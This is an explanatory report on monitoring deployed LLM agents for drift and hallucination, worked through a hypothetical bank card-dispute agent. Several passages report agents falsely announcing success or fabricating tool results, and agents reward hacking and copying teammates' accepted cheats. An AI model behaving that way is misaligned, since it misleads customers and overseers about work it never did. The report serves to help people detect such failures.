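# Monitoring deployed LLM agents for drift and hallucination: signals, re-validation triggers and the limits of dashboards

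## What does it mean for a deployed agent to drift or to hallucinate?

An LLM agent combines a large language model with instructions, software tools, retrieved documents and sometimes a memory, and takes several steps to finish a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, search records and take actions such as issuing refunds. An agent's work can get worse without any crash or error message. It still replies on time and in good prose, but more of its replies are wrong. Monitoring means collecting and analysing data from the running system to notice this. Most discussions of monitoring focus on drift and hallucination, and people use both words loosely.

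### A card-dispute agent

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle 10,000 card disputes a week. When a customer writes that a charge is wrong, the agent reads the letter, looks up the transactions, applies the bank's policy, files or refuses the dispute, and writes back. The trace is the stored record of one such task. It contains the letter, the model's outputs, each tool call with its result, and the final action.

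Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, established independently of the agent. For a dispute, it might be the decision of an experienced investigator with the whole file, or the outcome some weeks later, once it is clear whether the merchant has produced a receipt. Neither the agent's message that the case is closed nor a score from an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) counts as ground truth.

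Before launch, the agent went through validation, in which staff who had not built it tested it and documented their judgement that it was fit for this use. In 2% of cases they found a serious error, meaning that the agent refused a valid dispute, filed an invalid one or misinformed a customer about something that costs them money. The bank accepted that rate and set its tolerance at 3%. The agent handles 10,000 cases a week, so the bank has to notice a rise from 200 cases with serious errors to 300. The measurements taken at approval are the baseline for later comparison. The validators' cases with known answers became a fixed test set, which the bank reruns on the live agent at regular intervals. The bank also has a dashboard, an automated display of metrics and alerts with no recorded human judgement.

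### Four changes that go by the name of drift

Drift is a change over time in an agent's inputs, its behaviour or the correctness of its work, measured against a baseline. Authors classify it inconsistently. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a catalogue of measurement failures, uses one label, "model drift", for silent updates by the model's provider, shifts in incoming requests and the effect of overlong prompts. These problems need different fixes, so a bank benefits from distinguishing them.

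Statisticians write P(X) for the distribution of inputs, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines covariate drift as any change in P(X) between two dates. Suppose 90% of the bank's disputes are simple, and the agent makes serious errors on 1% of them. The other 10% concern subscriptions that the customer thought were cancelled, and the error rate on those is 11%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. Then a streaming company raises its prices, and subscription cases grow to 25% of disputes. The overall rate rises to 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 11% = 3.5%, which is over tolerance, although the agent handles each kind of dispute exactly as it did before.

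Concept drift, in its narrower sense, is a change in the right answer to the same input. On 1 March the bank cuts its time limit for disputes from 120 days to 90. From then on, the agent should refuse a dispute that arrives 100 days after the purchase, which it would have been right to file in February. An agent still working from the old policy document will get this wrong. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the term more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, P(X, y), so its definition also covers the example of the streaming company's customers.

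In behaviour drift, the agent starts to treat the same letter differently under the same policy. For example, after the provider replaces the underlying model, the agent might begin to ask for a receipt before it files anything. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that new model versions, edited prompts and updated document collections can all have such effects with no visible change to the application's code. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) also lists random sampling, the chance involved in how a model picks each word, as a cause, which probably stretches the term too far. Sampling can produce two different replies to the same letter in one afternoon, whereas drift is a change in the mix of replies over many runs.

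An agent's behaviour can also change within one long session. A customer sends eleven messages, correcting amounts and adding dates, and by the end the agent is using a figure that the customer withdrew in message four. The next customer's session starts without this problem, so weekly averages may hardly change. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) summarises the 2025 Lost in Conversation experiments, in which performance over several turns fell by an average of 39% across 15 models, mostly because the models became less reliable rather than less able. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse when information arrived piece by piece. The losses were relatively large on action and database tasks, the tasks most similar to dispute handling.

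A session's length may matter less than what has accumulated in it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated fund to run for profit over 30 steps, while messages pressed them to put emissions first. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal. They then gave the models that had kept to the goal a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed, and several of them strayed too. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the goal.

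Long cases also fail more often simply because they have more steps, which is not drift. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, all H steps succeed with probability r^H. At 99% per step, that is 95% for five steps and 82% for twenty. In session drift, r itself falls along the way. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. The tasks were synthetic and the models mostly small or old, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

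*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines agent drift as progressive degradation, whether agents depart from the original intent, coordinate less well with each other or develop unintended strategies. Drifting systems succeeded in 50.6% of tasks, against 87.3% for stable ones, but both figures come from simulated workflows, not deployments. The definition also assumes that drift makes an agent worse, whereas a bank has to measure whether a change in its agent's behavior is harmful.

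### Three kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is an output that states as fact something that is false, unsupported by its sources, or contradicted by the agent's trace. Each of these three errors needs a different check.

If an agent writes that a merchant has gone into liquidation when the merchant is still trading, a checker needs outside facts to catch the error. If the agent writes that bank policy promises a provisional refund within five days, but the policy it retrieved contains no such promise, the checker needs only the policy and the reply. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) calls the first a failure of factuality and the second a failure of faithfulness. An unfaithful output may still be true. The bank may usually refund within five days, even though the agent had no grounds for writing that.

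Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination depends on the reference it is checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination, but someone who studies general question answering would not. They propose specifying the reference and a rule for conflicts between sources, and counting an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. The bank needs such a rule when, for example, a customer writes that a charge was £240 and the ledger shows £204. A reply that repeats £240 agrees with the customer's letter but is false according to the ledger, so somebody has to decide beforehand that the ledger takes precedence.

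Liu and colleagues mark a claim that nobody can evaluate as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination. A bank has reason to be stricter, since customers act on unsupported promises too. *HalluLens* (2025) is also lenient, because it does not count an answer as a hallucination if it was right until the world changed. By that rule, an agent that quotes the 120-day limit in March is only out of date. The bank should still count the error, since the customer has received a false statement, but the distinction is useful for choosing the right repair, which is a new policy document rather than a new model.

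The false claims most specific to agents are about their own actions. An agent may tell a customer "I have filed your dispute" when the trace shows no filing call, or shows one that returned an error. *HINTBench* (2026) calls it a "state false report" when the call failed. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) includes "execution hallucinations" as one of its five classes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses "overclaiming" and separates it from hallucination, because the agent's own tool records already contain the evidence against the claim. The bank can therefore check such a claim against its own trace without waiting for an investigator.

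Agents' false reports of success are common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the database in simulated customer service. In airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failures ended with the agent falsely announcing success, or roughly one task in ten overall. In telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently, only 3% of failures ended this way. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models from 2026 to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though reading a single line counted as touching it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap.

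Some of this comes from how tools report failures. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed were dishonest about it between 10% and 25% of the time, depending on their instructions. They either stated a result the tool had never returned or made up an excuse for not giving one. The biggest factor was whether the tool's response flagged the failure. A transaction lookup that breaks and returns an empty list with no error message therefore makes fabrication more likely.

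*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) treats hallucinated actions as the subset of wrong actions that are unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or its current observations. An agent that reads all of this correctly but misjudges a borderline case has made an error but has not hallucinated.

### Confident errors and calibration

A confident error is a wrong output with no sign of doubt in its wording or its measured confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, across many answers. If the dispute agent is well calibrated and attaches 90% confidence to each of a thousand decisions, about 900 of them should be right.

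Agents have tended to fall well short of this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the chance that completed work on software tasks had succeeded. Agents built on a GPT model estimated 73% on average, while the true success rate was 35%. Gemini agents averaged 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude agents averaged 61% against 27%.

Even a well-calibrated agent can still make confident errors. A dispute agent that reports 98% confidence in every decision and is right 98% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it also reports 98% confidence in all 200 of its weekly errors. To find those errors, the bank needs confidence scores that differ between correct and incorrect decisions.

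### Stable and wrong, changed and no worse

An agent drifts when its behavior changes from how it behaved in the past, and it hallucinates when its output doesn't match a reference, so either can happen without the other.

Suppose the agent has promised customers the five-day refund since its first day, although the bank never made that promise. The validators' test cases didn't cover refund timing, so nobody noticed the error, and it is part of the baseline. Every weekly comparison therefore shows no change, even though the agent is still misinforming customers.

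Now suppose the provider updates the model in May. Replies become a third shorter, the agent consults the policy before the transactions instead of after, and most behavioural measures change sharply. Investigators recheck a large sample of cases and find serious errors in 2%, as before, so the agent has drifted without leaving its customers worse off.

### Monitoring in six stages

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Their paper, dated November 2026, is a multivocal literature review, covering "grey" material such as product pages and preprints as well as academic publications. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results. They kept 60 of the 7,186 hits after reading titles, abstracts and then full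 texts, and added 34 sources by following citations in both directions. Of these 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 grey, and 39 of the 94 are websites for monitoring tools. Two authors screened every item independently, but they did not formally assess the sources' quality because they wanted breadth.

At the dispute desk, defining means choosing the measures, the baseline and the thresholds, such as an alert if the share of refused disputes moves four percentage points from its baseline. Observing means capturing letters, replies and traces. Detecting means using statistical tests, an LLM judge or fixed rules to pick out candidate findings from these records. One such rule flags any reply that claims a filing when the trace has no successful filing call. An alert, a report or a dashboard then notifies someone. In the analysis stage, a person reads traces and might find that the extra refusals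 all concern one merchant. Responding means changing the system.

Software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the defining and analysing. The review lists only two response techniques, automated retraining and guardrails that block unacceptable output. A bank that rents its model from a provider often cannot retrain it, but it can re-validate it, which means repeating all or part of the validation after approval. A trigger is a condition, written in advance, that requires a named response such as re-validation. Without a trigger, nobody is obliged to act on an alert.

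For systems built on language models, Naveed and colleagues add the quality of generated text and retrieved documents to what should be monitored. For agents, they add another layer that covers planning, memory, tool choice and tool execution. A satisfactory final reply can hide needless loops, invalid tool calls or a half-finished task, so monitoring should inspect the agent's trace.

There is little evidence that any of this works. Of the 78 sources presenting an approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, 46 are grey literature and 33 are tool websites, which means much of the advice on monitoring agents comes from companies that sell monitoring. Feature drift, a shift in the inputs, is among the properties covered most often, but only two of the 94 sources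 cover concept drift, as in the example of the new 90-day limit.

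## Why does an agent get worse when its owner has changed nothing?

The bank's dispute agent depends on many things that the team running it does not control. The bank rents the model from a provider and reaches it through an API, which lets the bank's software send requests to the provider's. Another department runs the transaction lookup, the legal team writes the policy documents, and customers can write anything. The team can leave every instruction and line of code unchanged and still find, months later, that the agent makes more mistakes. The repair depends on the cause, and for some causes only the provider has the evidence.

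### A new model behind the same name

If the bank's software requests a model by a general name, the provider decides which version it gets. When the provider switches versions, the bank may notice only that the replies have changed, unless each response includes a version label and the trace records it. Some providers sell dated snapshots, which let a customer stay on one version until the provider retires it.

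The best-known early demonstration is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. On a test of whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Much of GPT-4's drop in accuracy came from a change in how it answered. The prompt told it to work step by step. The March version did so, in replies averaging 638 characters, but the June version usually gave only an answer, nearly always that the number was not prime. Half the numbers were not prime, so it was right about half the time. It would have scored almost perfectly on a list without primes. Without the step-by-step instruction, the gap between the versions was much smaller, with accuracy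 of 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June.

One objection to the study is that part of the change it measured was only in output format, and its own data support this. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, and the testing site could not run code with those marks. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% of the problems, against 52% for the March version, so its programming had improved.

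For an agent, though, format can matter as much as content, because other software has to read the model's output. Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its accuracy with GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, apparently in part because the March version had not used the reply format that the agent's software required. In one case the model found the right answer, but the software returned an error message.

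An average can also move only a little when many answers change. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A dispute agent could stay at a 2% error rate after an update but make wrong decisions for a different group of customers.

Current models can differ greatly. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to pass its check. At the dispute desk, this might mean marking cases as closed without filing them. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs averaged over 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents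 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

A provider is unlikely to serve a rival's model under its own name, so that range overstates what a silent update could do. It is closer to what could happen if a bank let software route each request to the cheapest supplier. But models from the same company also differ. Faisal gives 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. These estimates are rough (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), and they describe Gray Swan's scenarios, not card disputes. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it funds the public ones itself.

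### The same model, served badly

An agent can also get worse because of faults in the systems that run its model, even if the model itself stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three such faults, which affected its Claude models and overlapped during August and early September.

On 5 August, a routing error at Anthropic began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September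 and finished rolling it out on its own platforms on 16 September.

On 25 August, a faulty configuration reached another set of servers, and Claude began to put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies and obvious syntax errors into some code. This lasted three days for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and eight days for Sonnet 4. In the same week, engineers changed the code that picks each next word. The change exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that turns the model's code into machine instructions, and the bug sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. The engineers had removed a December 2024 workaround that had been hiding the bug, because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. They confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 as well.

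Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trials on small groups of users, but none of these caught the faults. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

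A fault in 0.8% of requests can reach a much larger share of an agent's cases. Suppose the dispute agent calls the model ten times per case, and each call has an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a bad server. Then 1 − 0.992^10, or 7.7%, of cases include at least one bad call. If the serious-error rate in those cases is 12% instead of 2%, the overall rate rises to about 2.8%. That is 77 more serious errors a week, and the agent is still within its tolerance. (If bad calls cluster, as they did at Anthropic, they spoil fewer cases but do more damage in each.)

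The provider would have given the bank little help at the time. Willison (2025), in *9th September 2025*, quoted the status notice that dated the Sonnet 4 routing fault to 5 August to 4 September, so customers could learn those dates only after the fault was over. The first notice of a problem may contain almost no information. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October 2026, listed three affected API services and promised an update. Eight minutes later, a customer still could not tell from it whether the model's answers were wrong or only slow.

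### Changes in the software around the model

Providers also sell the software that turns a model into an agent, and that software changes too. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in the company's agent products. The API was unaffected, so a bank that had written its own agent software would have avoided the problem. A bank that had used Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for making agents, might have had a worse agent even though the underlying model was the same.

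On 4 March, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because some users were waiting so long that the program looked frozen. It restored the old setting on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but a bug caused the software to keep clearing it at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The code had passed human and automated review and several kinds of test. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

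On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for taking seven weeks to explain, and argued that developers need information during an incident as well as a detailed account afterwards.

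Both postmortems are a company's account of its own faults, and outsiders can't check most of the details. According to both, users noticed the decline before the provider's tests detected it. A bank's customers are less able than programmers to notice a decline, because a programmer can see that code doesn't run, while a customer who receives a polite but mistaken refusal may believe it.

The traces would have contained some evidence of these faults. Stray foreign characters and repeated tool calls are easy to search for. Lower reasoning effort might appear only as shorter processing times, which a bank could easily mistake for an improvement.

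### Testing which model an API serves

A provider may also change a model to save money, and its customers may not know. One way is quantisation, which stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision. This makes the model cheaper to run but can make it less capable.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that a customer can run from outside. The customer sends a set of prompts, say 25, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten replies to each prompt from both. A simple measure scores how alike any two replies to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If the API really serves the trusted model, a reply from the API should resemble a reply from the copy as much as two replies from the copy resemble each other. The test statistic is therefore:

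average similarity within the copy's replies + average similarity within the API's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two

The test statistic is close to zero when the models are the same. Repeatedly drawing both sets of replies from the trusted copy and recomputing the statistic shows how far it can stray from zero by chance. In simulations with quantised models and models that hide a statistical watermark in their text, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%.

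They then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model sold by a particular company, in the summer of 2024. All offered versions of Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes, so a trusted copy was available. Eleven of the 31 differed from Meta's version. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the model's output. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider learned of the work before its release.

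Outputs can differ without being worse. Gao and colleagues checked answers to programming problems and found that the measured distance between two providers' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Customers also can't use the test to determine whether a difference came from quantisation, a bug or an unannounced update.

For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the bank has no trusted copy, but it can check whether the service has changed by comparing today's replies with those it saved when it approved the agent. The bank has to save several replies to each prompt at approval, because it cannot collect them after the provider changes the model.

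A dishonest provider could try to beat such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that substitute a cheaper model for a random share of requests, or that recognise test questions and answer them with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The bank has plenty of suitable material in its old dispute letters.

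### Stale documents and altered tools

Suppose the legal team adds the new 90-day policy to the agent's document collection in March but forgets to remove the 120-day version. The two texts are almost identical apart from the number, so the search software sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and the agent follows whichever it receives. A check that compares the reply with the retrieved passage will find nothing wrong, even when the passage is outdated. If the trace stores the version and date of each retrieved document, it will contain the evidence, and whoever maintains the collection is best placed to recognise the problem.

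Tools can also change without the agent's owner noticing. Suppose the supplier of the transaction lookup starts returning amounts in pence instead of pounds. A £45 charge now arrives as 4500, and the agent treats it as a £4,500 claim. Every call succeeds, so no error appears in the logs. The supplier may have announced the change, perhaps to a mailing list that nobody on the agent team reads. The bank can find the change by comparing this week's stored tool results with last month's. Its fixed test set may miss it if the tests replay recorded tool results to save money instead of calling the live service.

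### Memory and long histories

Some agents carry notes from one case to the next. If the dispute agent once writes that a merchant never replies and that waiting for a receipt is pointless, it may skip the wait in every later case involving that merchant. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "mis-evolution" for the risk that agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools.

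*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides strong evidence that a shared record can change what agents do. It describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions. When that record was empty, 33% of them cheated in the first round to pass an automated check. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Labelling the cheat as rejected did not help much, since most agents copied it anyway. The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

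These experiments were about cheating on tests, which is quite different from making ordinary mistakes on disputes. But they used real models and changed one thing at a time, and they give the bank a reason to delete a bad note and not just correct the case that produced it.

The paper that named agent drift has much weaker evidence. Rath reports that detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, such as tool calls or messages between agents, and sped up over time. Every figure in the paper comes from a simulation of 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance, and even the correct answers came from the simulation's own settings. The results therefore follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure how quickly deployed agents decay.

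Rath tracks drift with an Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures, such as the similarity of outputs, the order of tool calls and how often humans step in. A score of 1 means perfect stability. The index compares windows of 50 interactions with a baseline of the first 20, so a median of 73 interactions is close to the earliest point at which it could detect drift. The threshold is also inconsistent. In the method section, an alarm requires the index to stay below 0.75 for three windows in a row, but the median of 73 is based on the first fall below 0.85.

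The proposed remedies are sensible enough to try, although their benefits have also been measured only in simulation. They include summarising old history, resetting agents that have drifted, and adding examples of good early work to the prompt. In the simulation, adding examples cut drift by 70.4%, more than either other remedy alone.

A bank can test for this cause by rerunning a batch of recent cases with the agent's memory emptied, since the bank usually stores that memory. If the errors disappear, the memory is at fault. Otherwise, the cause is something else. The ordinary fixed test set can't replace this check, because each test normally begins with a clean history.

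### Different customers and different rules

If the bank sorts incoming letters by type, it can see a change in its mix of cases, such as the rise in subscription disputes after the streaming company's price increase. The provider sees nothing unusual, and the test set gives the same score as before because its mix of cases is fixed.

The bank's staff can also raise the agent's error rate by making a useful change elsewhere. Suppose the app team adds a button that settles 6,000 of the 9,000 simple disputes each week without the agent. The agent is left with 3,000 simple cases, at a 1% error rate, and 1,000 subscription cases, at 11%. It now makes 30 + 110 = 140 serious errors a week in 4,000 cases, down from 200, but its error rate has risen to 3.5%, which is past the tolerance. The agent itself has not changed, though the bank might still want a better one for subscription disputes.

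A change in the law or in the bank's policy is the easiest cause to anticipate because it usually has a published start date, but it may not show up in the agent's traces. If a new law shortens the time the bank has to refund a customer and the bank has not yet revised its policy, the agent will keep quoting the policy accurately and giving customers the wrong date. The legal team can know from the first day that the policy is out of date, but the agent team may not find out until customers complain.

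Such a change also makes the fixed test set out of date. Its recorded answers follow the old 120-day limit, so until somebody corrects them, an agent that still uses that limit will pass and one that uses the new limit will fail.

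## Which signals show that an agent's inputs or behaviour have changed?

The bank may wait weeks to learn whether the agent decided a dispute correctly, but it has the customer's letter and the agent's trace the same day. It can therefore look for changes before it can count errors, by comparing this week's letters and traces with those from when the agent was approved. Lenders have done the same with credit scorecards for decades. They may wait twelve months to learn whether a scorecard correctly predicted that a borrower would default or repay, so in the meantime they check whether new applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build the scorecard.

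### The mix of cases

Their usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank sorts cases into categories and writes q for a category's share of cases in the baseline and p for its share now. Then it adds up one term per category:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Suppose that at approval 60% of disputes concerned charges the customer didn't recognise, 30% goods that never arrived and 10% cancelled subscriptions. This week the shares are 45%, 35% and 20%.

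| Dispute type | q | p | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised charge | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.288 | 0.043 |
| Goods not received | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | +0.154 | 0.008 |
| Cancelled subscription | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | +0.693 | 0.069 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.120** |

The product of p − q and ln(p/q) is never negative because the two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. Subscriptions account for more than half of the total because their share doubled.

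By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and the bands to Lewis (1994), who did not tie the bands to any particular size of shift or allow for chance. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also points out that people use the bands without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

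In a small sample, chance alone can produce a high PSI. If the mix of cases has not changed, PSI multiplied by the number of cases, n, roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on the number of categories. With three categories, chance pushes PSI above 6/n about one time in twenty. For 50 cases that limit is 0.12, so the result in the table could easily be noise. For the bank's 10,000 weekly cases the limit is 0.0006, so a PSI of 0.12 would be far too large to be chance.

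Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten equal categories and found that the index crossed the 0.25 threshold 24% of the time, although nothing had changed. With 500 cases and a real shift whose true index was 0.1, it crossed the threshold only 0.03% of the time. They treat the rarity of these alarms as a defect, which seems harsh, because an index with a true value of 0.1 should seldom reach 0.25.

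Replacing the bands with a test of statistical significance creates a different problem, because with large samples the test flags changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 100,000 customers whose share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although few lenders would care about the change. At the dispute desk, a rise in the share of subscription cases from 10% to 11% would also be statistically significant at 10,000 cases a week, but it would raise the expected error rate only from 2% to 2.1%.

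It makes more sense to decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, as Potgieter and colleagues' alternative to PSI requires. The user specifies the largest tolerable change in any category's share, which is then used to calculate an alarm level that allows for sample size. The bank can work out its tolerable change from error rates. The agent makes serious errors on 11% of subscription cases and 1% of the rest, so its overall serious-error rate reaches the 3% tolerance when subscriptions make up 20% of disputes. They make up 20% this week, but the week's PSI is only near the bottom of the "investigate" band. If the bank had combined unrecognised charges and missing goods into one category, the PSI would have been 0.08, which requires no action under the customary rule.

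PSI also fails when a category is empty in one period, because the formula then gives infinity. A new kind of dispute, such as one about instalment payments, would cause this in its first week. Analysts often substitute a tiny share for the zero, but the result then depends on which share they chose.

### The text of the letters

Tracking categories only reveals shifts between the categories someone has defined. If fraudsters start sending the same invented story about missing parcels, the share of each dispute type may hardly change. The bank can compare the letters themselves using an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It might compare the lists for 500 letters from the approval period with those for 500 from this week, and measure how far apart the two sets are.

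One common distance is maximum mean discrepancy, which Gao and colleagues used to test whether an API served the advertised model. It compares the average similarity of letters within each set with the average similarity between the sets. The result is near zero if the two sets are alike, but there is no standard threshold for when it is too large.

A permutation test supplies one. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes the combination for software that recognises malicious programs, and it works the same way for letters:

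1. Measure the distance between the 500 old letters and the 500 new ones.
2. Mix all 1,000 letters, deal them at random into two piles of 500 and measure the distance between the piles.
3. Repeat the shuffle, say, 1,000 times.
4. Count how many shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one.

Shuffling mixes the dates, so the distances between the shuffled piles show what chance alone produces. If only four in a thousand match the real distance, chance is an unlikely explanation.

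The best distance measure depends on the kind of change. In experiments in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), maximum mean discrepancy worked well when the average of the data moved, while other distances did better when the data became more spread out. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, use nearest neighbours instead of averages. They pool the old and new items and count how many old items have another old item as their nearest neighbour. If the two groups are the same size and nothing has changed, about half should. If 80% do, many of the new items are unlike the old ones. They designed the test for samples of very different sizes and tried it on machine-written text and hallucinations, not on customers' letters over time.

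A permutation test assumes that, if nothing has changed, a letter could equally well have come from either period. This assumption fails for real letters because disputes in the week after Christmas differ from those in June every year. The bank should first run the test on pairs of ordinary weeks to see how often it raises a false alarm.

Even a correct alarm does not show what changed, so somebody has to read the new letters whose embeddings are furthest from those of the old letters. The bank's app might now put a standard greeting at the top of every letter, which shifts all the embeddings even though the disputes are the same as before. Conversely, two letters that differ only in the date of purchase have almost the same embedding, though one may fall inside the 90-day limit and the other outside it.

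### What the agent does

The bank can see how the agent behaves from its traces, even if it doesn't know whether any decision was correct. Each signal has at least one harmless explanation.

| Signal | What a rise may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per case | The agent is repeating itself or has lost track | Harder cases, or a new instruction to check more |
| Unusual order of tool calls | The agent files disputes before it reads the policy | A new model reaches the same answers by another route |
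| Retries | A tool is failing, or the agent sends it badly formed requests | A short outage |
| Refused disputes | The agent misreads the policy | A stricter policy, or more invalid claims |
| Escalations to staff | The agent can't finish cases that it used to finish | Harder cases, or an instruction to ask sooner |
| Human overrides | The agent makes more wrong decisions | Reviewers have become more experienced |
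| Cost per case | The agent is stuck in loops or writes needlessly long replies | Higher prices, or longer letters |

Researchers have studied step count more closely than other signals, mainly in programming agents. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. Step count is less useful as a warning sign than this suggests, because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often.

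Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, separated the two effects with 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted the same 500 programming tasks. Within a single agent's runs, failures were longer than successes. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs tended to be longer. Short runs can also be a bad sign because some models "fail fast", giving up early on difficult tasks (*AgentProcessBench*, 2026). A dispute agent that refuses a claim after a single lookup will look efficient even if it gave up too soon.

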